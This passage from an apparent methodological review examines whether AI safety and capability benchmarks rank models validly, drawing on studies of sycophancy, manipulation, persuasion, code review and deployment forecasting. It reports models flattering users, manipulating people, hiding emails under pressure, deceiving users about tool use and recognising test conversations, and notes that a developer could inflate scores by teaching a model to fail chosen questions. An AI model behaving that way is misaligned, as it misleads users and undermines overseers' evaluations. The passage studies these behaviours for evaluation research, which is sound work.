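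Ren and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that correlates highly with capability is probably measuring capability. The poetry example suggests some caution, because a separate quality can improve alongside capability. If developers with the most computing power also did the most safety training, a good safety test would correlate with capability too. The correlation does show that a higher score alone is poor evidence of extra work on safety. As Ren and colleagues say, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since random numbers would also produce one.

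### Removing general ability

The simplest remedy is to compare models of similar ability, as with the four new models in the example. But when the real differences between models are small, chance has more influence on their order, so even two good tests of the same skill may rank them differently.

If two equally precise tests measure exactly the same skill and their errors are independent, the expected correlation between their scores is

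r = σ² / (σ² + e²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' true scores and e is the standard error of a measured score. The 50-task repair benchmark described earlier had a standard error of about 7 points. With a varied group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, two such benchmarks would have a correlation of 400/449, or 0.89. With similar models and a standard deviation of 5 points, it would be 25/74, or 0.34. Low agreement among the leading models could therefore mean only that the benchmarks are too short. With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the expected correlation 0.91.

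Another remedy is to keep all the models and subtract the part of each score that general ability predicts. Wang and colleagues did this using two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. They converted all scores to ranks, used the knowledge ranks to predict the ranks on two safety tests, and correlated what was left over. After this adjustment, AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with a test of whether models comply with forbidden requests when users try to trick them. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so they should agree if both are sound. With only 19 models from eight developers, though, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. The adjustment also removes only the effect of abilities that the two knowledge tests measure, which may not include planning or using tools.

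Desai and colleagues did not make this adjustment, but they suggest it as future work. Until someone does it, general ability could still explain part of BBQ's link with reasoning, as well as the failure to separate one capability from another.

Latent factor models go further and try to estimate several abilities at once. Psychologists developed them to study human intelligence. The model treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities, called factors, plus measurement error:

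score = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + error

A computer calculates the weights that best reproduce the correlations between the benchmarks. If the reasoning tests all had large weights on one factor and the knowledge tests on another, that would be evidence of two distinct abilities.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, applied this method to 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size, measured in parameters. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it is largely a stand-in for size rather than an ability.

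The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" that explicitly includes size and assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. With this model, the dominant factor disappeared, and three smaller ones accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some understanding of meaning, and keeping track of many steps.

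This may be due more to the curve than to size. A version with the curve but without size divided the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The new model's average error in predicting scores on held-out tasks was also lower than an established method's, at 1.16 against 1.47, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64).

The remaining correlation of 0.48 is hard to interpret. Models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data, which would also affect every task at once, so some of this correlation probably still reflects general ability. Developers of leading commercial models seldom publish parameter counts, so we can't adjust for size when comparing many of the models that people most want to compare.

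## Whether rankings match behaviour known from outside the benchmark

Comparing benchmarks with one another, even after adjusting for general ability, cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Finding such a mistake requires outside knowledge of how the models behave. Occasionally researchers know how a model behaves because they made it behave that way, or because its developer had to withdraw it. More often, they have observed the same models in a different setting. The published checks suggest that benchmarks can identify blatant behaviour fairly well, but that their rankings of ordinary models often don't hold in other settings.

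### What makes outside knowledge independent

Suppose the designer of the repair benchmark asks five engineers to rank the models by how well they fix bugs, and the engineers' ranking matches the benchmark's. The match is good evidence only if the engineers formed their opinions independently of the benchmark. If they tried the models on the benchmark's own tasks, both rankings depend on the same luck and the same faulty tasks. If they had a language model judge the repairs, and the benchmark uses the same model as its grader, both rankings contain that model's biases. If they recently read the published leaderboard, they may just be repeating its scores.

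The designer should also write down the expected ranking before seeing the results, because almost any ranking is easy to explain afterwards. For example, if a small model beats a large one on a test of honesty, the designer could say that the small model was too simple to deceive anybody, but could credit better training if the large model wins.

The expectation can be a partial ranking. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) tested four measures of a benchmark's quality. They had five language models write customer-service benchmarks and sorted the models into three tiers, with two strong models, two medium ones and one small one. They expected stronger models to write better benchmarks, but predicted nothing about the order within a tier. This gave eight pairs with a predicted order, and they counted how many of them each measure ranked as expected.

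The same method works for ranking models. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, only four satisfy all eight predicted pairs, so a random ranking would pass about 3% of the time. With three strong models and two weak ones, 12 orders would pass, or 10%. A tiered prediction leaves open the orders the designer doesn't know, but it still depends on the tiers being right. Koren and colleagues assumed that stronger models write better benchmarks, which is plausible but not certain. They had a stronger basis for their prediction when they deliberately damaged benchmarks by swapping the expected answers of up to 80% of the tasks, and they confirmed that the measure of consistency fell.

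### Models with a deliberate quirk

Researchers can do something similar to a model. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that writes and runs tests for a behaviour the user specifies. One language model invents scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour. A model then plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model being tested. A judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

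To test whether that number is meaningful, the researchers created ten quirky models. Each was Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a system prompt (a standing instruction that the user doesn't see) calling for a particular behaviour, such as flattering people or defending the moral worth of objects. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each quirky model and 50 with the same model without the instruction, and repeated this three times. The judge could not see the instruction. Bloom clearly distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten quirks.

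The exception was self-promotion. When Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the unmodified model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to do so. Bloom's scores may well have been right, and if so, the researchers were wrong to assume that the ordinary model lacked the quirk. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, but anyone with the transcripts can check it.

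The test is not fully independent, because the instruction that created each quirk repeated, word for word, the description that Bloom used to write its scenarios. Bloom therefore detected flattery in a model that had been instructed to flatter in exactly the sense described. It might miss a model that flatters in a way the description leaves out. A model that had picked up the quirk by accident during training would be a harder test.

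Even a behaviour planted on purpose can be hard to bring out. One quirk made the model grow more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the average scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by only about one point, compared with about six when other models ran them. A test that fails to bring out a planted behaviour will probably miss subtler ones too, so checking for planted behaviours is a useful minimum.

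The researchers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores as judge had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels, the highest of the 11 judges they tried. The team had refined the judge's prompts in response to mistakes by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped these two. The correlation also measures only how well a judge orders transcripts. Many of these were chosen to span the range of scores, so a judge can order them well and still rank similar models incorrectly.

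Gupta and colleagues then tried to reproduce an existing ranking of models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its testing report for the release, had compared four Claude models for self-preferential bias. This is a model's tendency to favour an option because it is the model's own. Bloom ranked the four models in the same order. A random order would match 1 time in 24, so luck is unlikely. But the researchers had given Bloom example transcripts that mirrored the system card's test, and both tests came from Anthropic. The match shows that Bloom can rebuild an earlier test and get the same ranking, which is a weaker result than agreement between two independent tests.

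The order also depended on Bloom's settings. Agreement among the rankings (Kendall's W) was 0.66 when Gupta and colleagues varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation. When they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned, it was 0.38, not much above the 0.25 expected by chance. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased under nearly every setting, but the order of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 changed.

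### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI accidentally created a quirky model in 2025. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was strikingly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched the update. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the update's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the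 wrong decision.

After this episode, any sycophancy benchmark should score the version OpenAI withdrew as more sycophantic than the one it restored. We know this order from public use, so it doesn't depend on any benchmark's tasks or grader, and the prediction is easy to write down in advance. If a benchmark reversed the order, that would be a strong reason to doubt that it measures sycophancy.

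The users' reactions were also independent of OpenAI's tests, but they were misleading because they measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. Outside evidence, however independent, therefore has to concern the same construct as the benchmark. The testers' vague unease was a better guide here than the users' ratings. But this is one case judged in hindsight, and it doesn't show how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

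### Why blatant cases are not enough

Passing the GPT-4o test, or separating nine quirks out of ten, doesn't show that a benchmark can put ordinary models in the right order. One reason is chance. Suppose a quirky model flatters in 80% of conversations and the unmodified one in 10%. With 50 conversations each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.1 × 0.9/50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The real difference is 70 points, ten times as large, so the benchmark will practically always detect it.

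Now suppose two ordinary models flatter in 12% and 16% of conversations. The standard error is still about 7 points, but the difference is only 4. The benchmark would tie them or reverse their order about one time in three. Reducing the standard error to 2 points, half the size of the difference, would take about 600 conversations with each model.

More conversations won't help if the grader measures the wrong trait. A grader that scores warmth as sycophancy would have flagged the GPT-4o update, which was presumably both warm and sycophantic. But it would also rate a friendly model that corrects its users as more sycophantic than a curt one that agrees with everything they say. Checking for this error requires models that are warm but not sycophantic, or sycophantic but not warm, ranked for sycophancy by observing their behaviour outside the benchmark.

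### Questionnaire answers and rated behaviour

Some researchers give language models personality questionnaires. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether the models' answers match their behaviour. Earlier studies had found that they don't, but used questionnaires designed for people, which may cover the wrong things. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that language models are known for, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. He registered his plan before collecting the data.

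The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times. Their answers to the 240 agree-or-disagree items grouped into five stable traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and confidence) and verbosity. The models then responded to 20 ordinary requests, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses on the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them. None of the three rated a model from its own developer.

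The table shows the correlations between the models' average scores.

| Trait | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The models' order by self-description was almost completely different from their order by people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick called itself a little less guarded than average, and people rated it well above. The two orders looked somewhat alike only on verbosity, and even there the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation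 of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

Unreliable human ratings would lower these correlations, so he corrected for that. If r is the observed correlation and r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the correlation without measurement noise would be approximately

r / √(r₁r₂)

The questionnaire was almost perfectly consistent, but the reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. Correcting for reliability raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 and leaves the other four between −0.18 and 0.26. The result for guardedness is the most convincing, because the human ratings of that trait were the most reliable and agreed well with the AI judges, yet the questionnaire matched neither.

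On responsiveness, Contreras found that the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same responses. With the AI judges as the only outside evidence, the questionnaire would have looked fairly good. The difference is significant (p = 0.04), but it comes from one uncorrected test, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. It is still a reason to be careful when a language model supplies both the score and the check on it, since both may reflect ideas about good behaviour that people don't share.

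### Persuasion and manipulation

Questionnaire answers are unusually weak evidence about behaviour, but rankings can also disagree when both tests measure what the models do. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models in six simulated situations, for a total of 13,590 runs. In the first five, the models bargained over tokens, argued for a false claim in front of jurors, shared a common fund, sold products with known defects, and sat on a hiring-style committee while secretly favouring one candidate. The researchers ranked the models in each situation by how much they manipulated when their instructions allowed it.

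The ten pairs of rankings had a mean rank correlation of 0.055. Four were negatively correlated, and the highest correlation was 0.55. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales conversations, so the order of the models changed, not just the overall rate of manipulation.

With only six models, the individual correlations mean little. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of that length has a standard deviation of 0.45, so even the −0.60 between the debate and the common fund could easily be chance. The average correlation is more informative, but the situations also measured different things. The debate score depended on how far the model moved the jurors towards the false claim, which takes skill, while the sales score counted misleading answers to a buyer's questions, which mainly takes willingness. Zaman and colleagues conclude that manipulation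 is not a stable trait of a model. Their results don't quite prove that, but they show that none of these five tests alone can identify the most manipulative model.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) follows this up with a broader comparison of nine published methods of measuring persuasiveness, all run on the same 15 models. In one method the model tries to get a simulated person to eat less meat, and in another it plays a con artist asking for money. In others it rewrites a text to be more persuasive or argues that a false statement is true. The researchers used the same language model as the target of persuasion and the same judge wherever a method needed one.

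For the eight methods that gave reliable scores, the mean rank correlation between methods was 0.25. Across all nine methods, seven models came first at least once. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on two methods and last on another. Most of the agreement came from the small models, which tended to rank near the bottom. Among the five most capable models, which regulators worry about most, the mean correlation was 0.00.

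Noise does not explain the low agreement well. When Dementaviciute and colleagues split each method's items in half and compared the scores, the reliability of the eight methods was between 0.82 and 0.99. Correcting for unreliability, with the same formula Contreras used, raised the mean correlation between methods only to 0.29. The methods shared a target and a judge, which should have made them agree more, so the low correlation is stronger evidence that they really disagree. Because no people took part, the study can't show which ranking would hold for human targets.

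Refusals explain some of the disagreement. In the main analysis, refused attempts scored zero, and leaving them out raised the mean correlation to 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game in which it had to trick its target into saying a secret word, so its zero there doesn't measure how well it could have played.

Models can also decline without openly refusing. When asked to argue for a false statement, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the statement in 64% of its paragraphs. When only the paragraphs that argued as asked were counted, it persuaded the target 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for all the models. Excluding the other paragraphs raised the method's mean correlation with the other reliable methods from −0.26 to 0.38. Models may choose to argue mainly for the statements that are easiest to defend, so 91% could overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's skill. Still, a model that scored low on the original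 test was evidently unwilling to argue for false statements rather than unpersuasive.

The five methods that asked for honest persuasion agreed moderately well, with a mean correlation of 0.56, compared with only 0.03 for the three that asked for manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried 18 ways of grouping the methods, and none, including this sensible-looking one, remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number they had tried.

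### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

In programming, outside evidence can come from the people who maintain the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the projects they were written for. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from five models. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a given change, or which model.

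The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so even a good change had a fair chance of rejection. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the automated grader's, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that the grader passes. Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work, since they had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review.

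There is strong evidence that the scores were too high, but it is less clear whether the ranking of the models changed. METR converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Horizon by the automated grader | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
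| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 is first in both columns, but GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, so the drop may be real. But these horizons are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks take people similar amounts of time and the calculation has to extrapolate. The grader hadn't separated the three leading models by much, so a buyer had little basis for choosing among them before the maintainers looked at the code. For the main analysis, maintainers reviewed 60 solutions from Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Sonnet 4.5.

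### Forecasts of behaviour after release

Companies that run their own models can compare test results with how the models behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI for four models in the GPT-5 series, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model and replaced its last reply with one written by the new model. They then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the data from actual use, but they analysed the earlier releases in hindsight.

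Predicting whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model amounts to ranking two models. OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 comparisons where the true rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, those tests got the direction right seven times, about what chance would give. The simulated conversations got it right 12 times.

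The usual tests may have done badly because their prompts are unlike ordinary conversations. Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. When prompted to judge whether a conversation was a test, separate copies of GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The tests are therefore easy to recognise, but this doesn't show that the models changed their behaviour as a result.

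Williams and colleagues predicted a rate for GPT-5.4 that was 21 times too low for one misbehaviour, using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the later measurements, so any kind of misbehaviour they overlook would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate. The study meets the requirement of a prior prediction better than most, but it does not meet the requirement of a separate grader.

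Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations. When the researchers used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, they correctly predicted in 63.9% of cases which of two models would misbehave less. That is better than guessing, but not good enough to choose between two models on one comparison.

### Where the fault lies

When a benchmark disagrees with outside evidence, the benchmark is more likely to be wrong if the outside evidence is reliable, concerns the same construct and comes from more than one source. Contreras's results for guardedness come close to meeting these conditions, and the questionnaire fails as a guide to how cautious a model is. People and AI judges agreed about which models were cautious, but the questionnaire results differed from both. When Contreras replaced statements such as "I tend to" with short scenarios about the same habits, the new ranking of models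 was unrelated to the original one (a mean correlation of −0.07).

The same study contains a bad piece of outside evidence. Contreras had a program count words and phrases typical of refusals. The counts had a correlation of 0.39 with the models' own answers about guardedness, which could have passed for support, but a correlation of −0.42 with people's ratings of guardedness, so he didn't rely on them. Outside evidence needs checking before it is compared with the benchmark, because someone who checks it only after a disagreement will tend to find fault with whatever contradicts the benchmark and leave the rest alone.

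METR's 68% is a good example of such a check. The maintainers also turned down nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, and without that figure a reader might have blamed the models for every rejection.

Sometimes both results are right but describe different conditions. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that identified the medical condition correctly in 95% of cases written by doctors. When patients described their symptoms to it, only 34% of them could name the right condition afterwards. The paper attributes 12 points of the 61-point gap to the way patients phrase their questions, 19 to the back-and-forth of conversation, and 30 to what patients did with the answers. The benchmark may have measured diagnosis well, but a clinic could not conclude from it that 95% of its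 patients would leave with the right answer. A drop like this would leave a ranking of models intact only if every model lost about as much.

A tendency can also vary with the situation. To show this, a researcher first has to establish that each test gives the same order when repeated, as Dementaviciute and colleagues did, because otherwise the disagreement could be noise. It also helps to look at one behaviour at a time. *Read and Ignore* (2026) compares ten self-directed agents in an empty test environment and in four public-service scenarios. When the models were ranked by how often they produced something, the order was similar in both settings (a rank correlation of 0.79). When they were ranked by how often they read the records available to them, the correlation was only 0.19, and one model's rate changed by 55 percentage points. A test in the empty environment would have predicted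 fairly well which agents produce something, but poorly which agents read the records first.

Any failed check can be explained away by saying that behaviour depends on the situation, so that explanation should be used to make predictions that can be tested. Zaman and colleagues noticed in their first five situations that wording and rewards mattered most when a model could misstate what it would do or act against someone's interests, while the difficulty of the task mattered most when it could misstate a fact. Before running the sixth, in which a model sorts someone's email under pressure to hide certain messages, they registered a prediction that wording would matter at least twice as much as difficulty, and it mattered about six times as much. They also predicted that no model would hide messages more than 5% of the time when told not to, but Llama 3.3 70B did so about 20% of the time.

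## What happens when a benchmark is fitted to a chosen ranking

Fitting a benchmark, also called tuning, means making design choices because they bring its ranking closer to a reference ranking. For example, if the repair benchmark ranks five models in an order that experienced engineers find absurd, the designer can drop some tasks, give others more weight or reword the grader's instructions until the engineers are satisfied. The fitted benchmark can be useful for predicting those engineers' opinions, but its agreement with them is no longer evidence that it measures its construct.

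### Agreement that could not have failed

Agreement with a ranking counts in a benchmark's favour only if a bad benchmark would probably have disagreed. Suppose a sound repair benchmark has a 60% chance of reaching a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 with the engineers' ranking, while a worthless one puts the five models in random order. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders (4.2%) reach that correlation, so the sound benchmark is about 14 times as likely to agree. Someone who started with even odds that the benchmark was sound should be about 94% confident after seeing it agree.

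Now suppose the designer builds 20 versions with different tasks and publishes the one that comes closest to the engineers' ranking. If the versions are worthless and their orders are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.9 is

1 − (115/120)^20 ≈ 0.57

A sound design would almost certainly reach 0.9 at least once in 20 tries, but it is now less than twice as likely to do so as a worthless one, so the same reader should be only about 64% confident that the benchmark is sound. A designer who keeps revising until the rankings match will report a match whether or not the benchmark is sound, so the reader's confidence should stay at 50%. The published correlation could be 0.9 in all three cases, so readers can't interpret it without knowing how many versions the designer tried.

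Versions of one benchmark are rarely independent, because they usually share most of their tasks. If all 20 produced the same order, the chance would stay at 4.2%. If they were four groups of five near-copies, it would be about 16%. But a designer who deliberately made versions that ranked the models differently could push the chance above 57%, up to a ceiling of 83% (20 × 5/120).

These figures apply to a designer who makes all the versions first and then picks one. Revising step by step is much more efficient, and the designer might sincerely describe it as fixing bugs. On average, a random order disagrees with the reference on five of the ten pairs, and each swap of two neighbours can correct one pair. A designer who keeps only the revisions that help therefore needs about four of them to get within one pair of the reference, which is a correlation of 0.9.

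Luck matters less when more models are compared. With ten models, a random order reaches 0.9 less than once in a thousand tries, so the chance that at least one of 20 independent versions does so is below 2%. But real benchmarks don't order models at random. Models with more general ability tend to rank higher on most benchmarks, so a benchmark that measures the wrong thing may start out quite close to the reference and need little adjustment.

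### A test made of noise

Psychologists knew about this problem long before machine learning. *Voodoo and circularity errors* (Vul and Pashler, 2012) credits Edward Cureton with showing that estimates of a test's predictive power are "baloney" if researchers use the same data to choose the test's items and to make the estimates.

Cureton's *Validity, Reliability, and Baloney* (1950) illustrates this with a test that could not have measured anything. For each of 29 students, he threw 85 numbered tags on a table and noted which ones landed with the number showing. He treated each tag as a test item and each landing as the student's answer. He then kept the 24 tags whose "answers" happened to fit the students' grades best. Scores on this 24-item test correlated .82 with the grades.

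A little arithmetic shows that he wasn't especially lucky. Among 29 people, the correlation between a random item and grades has a standard deviation of about 1/√28, or 0.19. Half the items will point the wrong way, but the tester can score those in reverse. The strongest 24 of 85 will then have an average correlation of about 0.30 with grades, purely by chance. If k items each have a correlation of r with the grades and are otherwise unrelated, their total has a correlation of

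R = kr / √(k + k(k − 1)r²)

With k = 24 and r = 0.30, R is 0.84. Each item is almost useless even in the data used to select it, but the chance errors that helped the items get selected all point in the same direction, so they add up. With a new class of students, the expected correlation would be zero.

A benchmark designer with only five models is in a worse position than Cureton. The standard deviation of a random task's correlation with the reference is 1/√4, or 0.5, so some useless tasks will appear excellent. Real benchmark tasks contain some signal, and selecting them against a reference may improve the benchmark. But the correlation measured on the models used for selection will exaggerate the improvement.

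The same mistake has turned up in several fields, including finance, epidemiology and genetics. Gelman (2009), in *A longstanding principle in statistics*, cites Cureton's paper as an example of his rule that whatever you do in statistics, somebody in psychometrics did it long before. In brain imaging, Vul and Pashler found that over half of the correlations they surveyed between brain activity and social behaviour came from regions that researchers had picked because the correlations there were high. They got the idea from critics who had applied an earlier imaging study's method to signals from the nasal cavity and found much the same "stable preferences" there as in the part of the brain that responds to faces.

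Vul and Pashler also point out that a stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. It lets through fewer false findings, but the findings that pass needed more luck to do so. If a designer publishes only versions with a correlation of at least 0.9, the published figure will probably overstate the true agreement by more than if the threshold were 0.7. The remedy is to use one set of data to choose the items and another to measure the agreement.

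### Fitting 21,065 questions

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, fitted benchmarks openly and tested them on models that had played no part in the fitting. Their method, BenchAlign, keeps the existing questions but gives each one a weight. If x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, model i's score is

sᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … 

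The method then looks for weights that put the models in a chosen order. It does this by minimising a pairwise loss,

L = Σ log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

which adds up a penalty for every pair in which the chosen order places model i above model j. The penalty is 0.13 if model i leads by two points, 0.69 if the two are level and 2.13 if model i trails by two. A computer reduces the total in small steps. For a given pair, a question that both models answered correctly, or both answered wrongly, makes no difference. A question that only the preferred model got right gains weight, and a question that only the other model got right loses weight.

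Weights can therefore become negative, so a correct answer to some questions lowers the model's score. Gutierrez and colleagues allow this because such questions help predict the ranking, and they found that forbidding negative weights made the results worse. This is reasonable for a predictor but very strange as a way to measure ability. A developer who learned the weights could raise a model's score by teaching it to fail certain questions.

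The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had 4,364 open models. They used 21,065 questions from five benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, science and reasoning.

The researchers took the target ranking from reward models rather than from people. Reward models are programs trained on comparisons between answers to predict which answers someone would prefer. They scored each language model's answers to a sixth benchmark, a test of following instructions, and these scores determined the ranking. Some of the reward models had learned from people's preferences, but the data on honesty came from judgements by GPT-4. The ranking therefore reflects "human preference" only indirectly, through the reward models and sometimes also through GPT-4.

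In the hardest test, the researchers fitted the weights to 3,852 smaller models and then ranked 142 models with more than 70 billion parameters. Agreement on the smaller models would have meant nothing, because there were more than five times as many adjustable weights as smaller models. Some choice of weights would almost certainly reproduce any order of those models exactly, even a random one.

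The table shows Spearman correlations with each target ranking. "Best single task" is whichever of the 52 existing tasks best matched the target. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers held out a random tenth of the models instead of the largest ones.

| Target ranking | Unweighted, 70B+ | Best single task, 70B+ | Fitted, 70B+ | Fitted, random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
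| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.154 | 0.492 | 0.707 | 0.876 |
| Helpfulness (GPT-2) | 0.044 | 0.306 | 0.333 | 0.804 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.199 | 0.536 | 0.706 | 0.894 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.188 | 0.490 | 0.659 | 0.891 |
| Coherence (ArmoRM) | 0.080 | 0.426 | 0.681 | 0.866 |
| Complexity (ArmoRM) | 0.205 | 0.448 | 0.540 | 0.845 |
| Verbosity (ArmoRM) | 0.104 | 0.355 | −0.037 | 0.700 |

Fitting can work. For the first target, the reweighted questions put 78% of the pairs of large models in the right order, compared with 54% for the unweighted ones. Cureton's tags could not have passed such a test. The researchers compared settings using results on held-out models, which may have raised the figures a little. But they used the same algorithm for all the main results, even though another did slightly better on one target, so the effect is probably small.

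The second row is much less impressive, because fitting gained almost nothing over picking one suitable task. The target comes from another reward model for helpfulness, built on the much older language model GPT-2. Weighting 21,065 questions to fit it raised the correlation from 0.044 to 0.333, while the best single task reached 0.306. The fitted benchmark and the single task were each right on 62% of pairs of models.

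Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that fitting is harder when a benchmark starts out almost unrelated to the target. The last column suggests that much of the difficulty came from extrapolating from small models to large ones, because the same GPT-2 ranking was quite predictable (0.804) when the held-out models were a random sample. The difference is even clearer for verbosity. The fitted benchmark predicted it well for a random tenth of the models but was useless for the largest.

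Randomly held-out models probably include many close relatives of the models used for fitting, since people often publish several modified copies of the same open model. A buyer usually wants to know about a new model unlike those already tested, so passing a test on the held-out models is only weak reassurance.

### Serving one consumer

The two helpfulness rankings can represent two consumers, people or companies that use benchmark results to make decisions. Gutierrez and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each ranking. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first set as "aligned with helpfulness", citing its correlation of 0.71 on unseen models. The second consumer also wants a helpful model, but even the weights fitted to that consumer's ranking reached a correlation of only 0.33.

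The researchers don't report how well the weights fitted to one ranking predicted the other. That would have been the most direct test, and the 0.71 can't answer the question by itself. If a benchmark's ranking has a correlation of a with one consumer's ranking, and that ranking has a correlation of q with another consumer's, the benchmark's correlation with the second consumer's ranking must lie between

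aq − √((1 − a²)(1 − q²)) and aq + √((1 − a²)(1 − q²))

With a = 0.71 and q = 0.5, this range runs from about −0.26 to 0.97. Two consumers could agree moderately, yet one could find the benchmark excellent and the other worse than useless. Even if their rankings correlated at 0.8, the benchmark's correlation with the second consumer's ranking could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.99.

Reward models can also disagree when they are trained on the same data. In a further experiment, four reward models trained on the same three data sets scored answers to difficult mathematics problems. Among language models above 13 billion parameters, the unweighted benchmark had a correlation of −0.215 with one of the resulting rankings and 0.298 with another. After the researchers fitted the benchmark to each ranking separately, the four correlations ranged from 0.261 to 0.571. A designer who fits a benchmark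 to one such ranking also fits it to the peculiarities of the reward model that produced it.

The figure for the GPT-2 ranking may be low simply because a small, old reward model is a poor judge of helpfulness. In that case, failing to match its ranking matters little. But someone who had only that ranking would not know this, and fitting a benchmark to it more closely would have reproduced more of its mistakes.

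### Physics without physics questions

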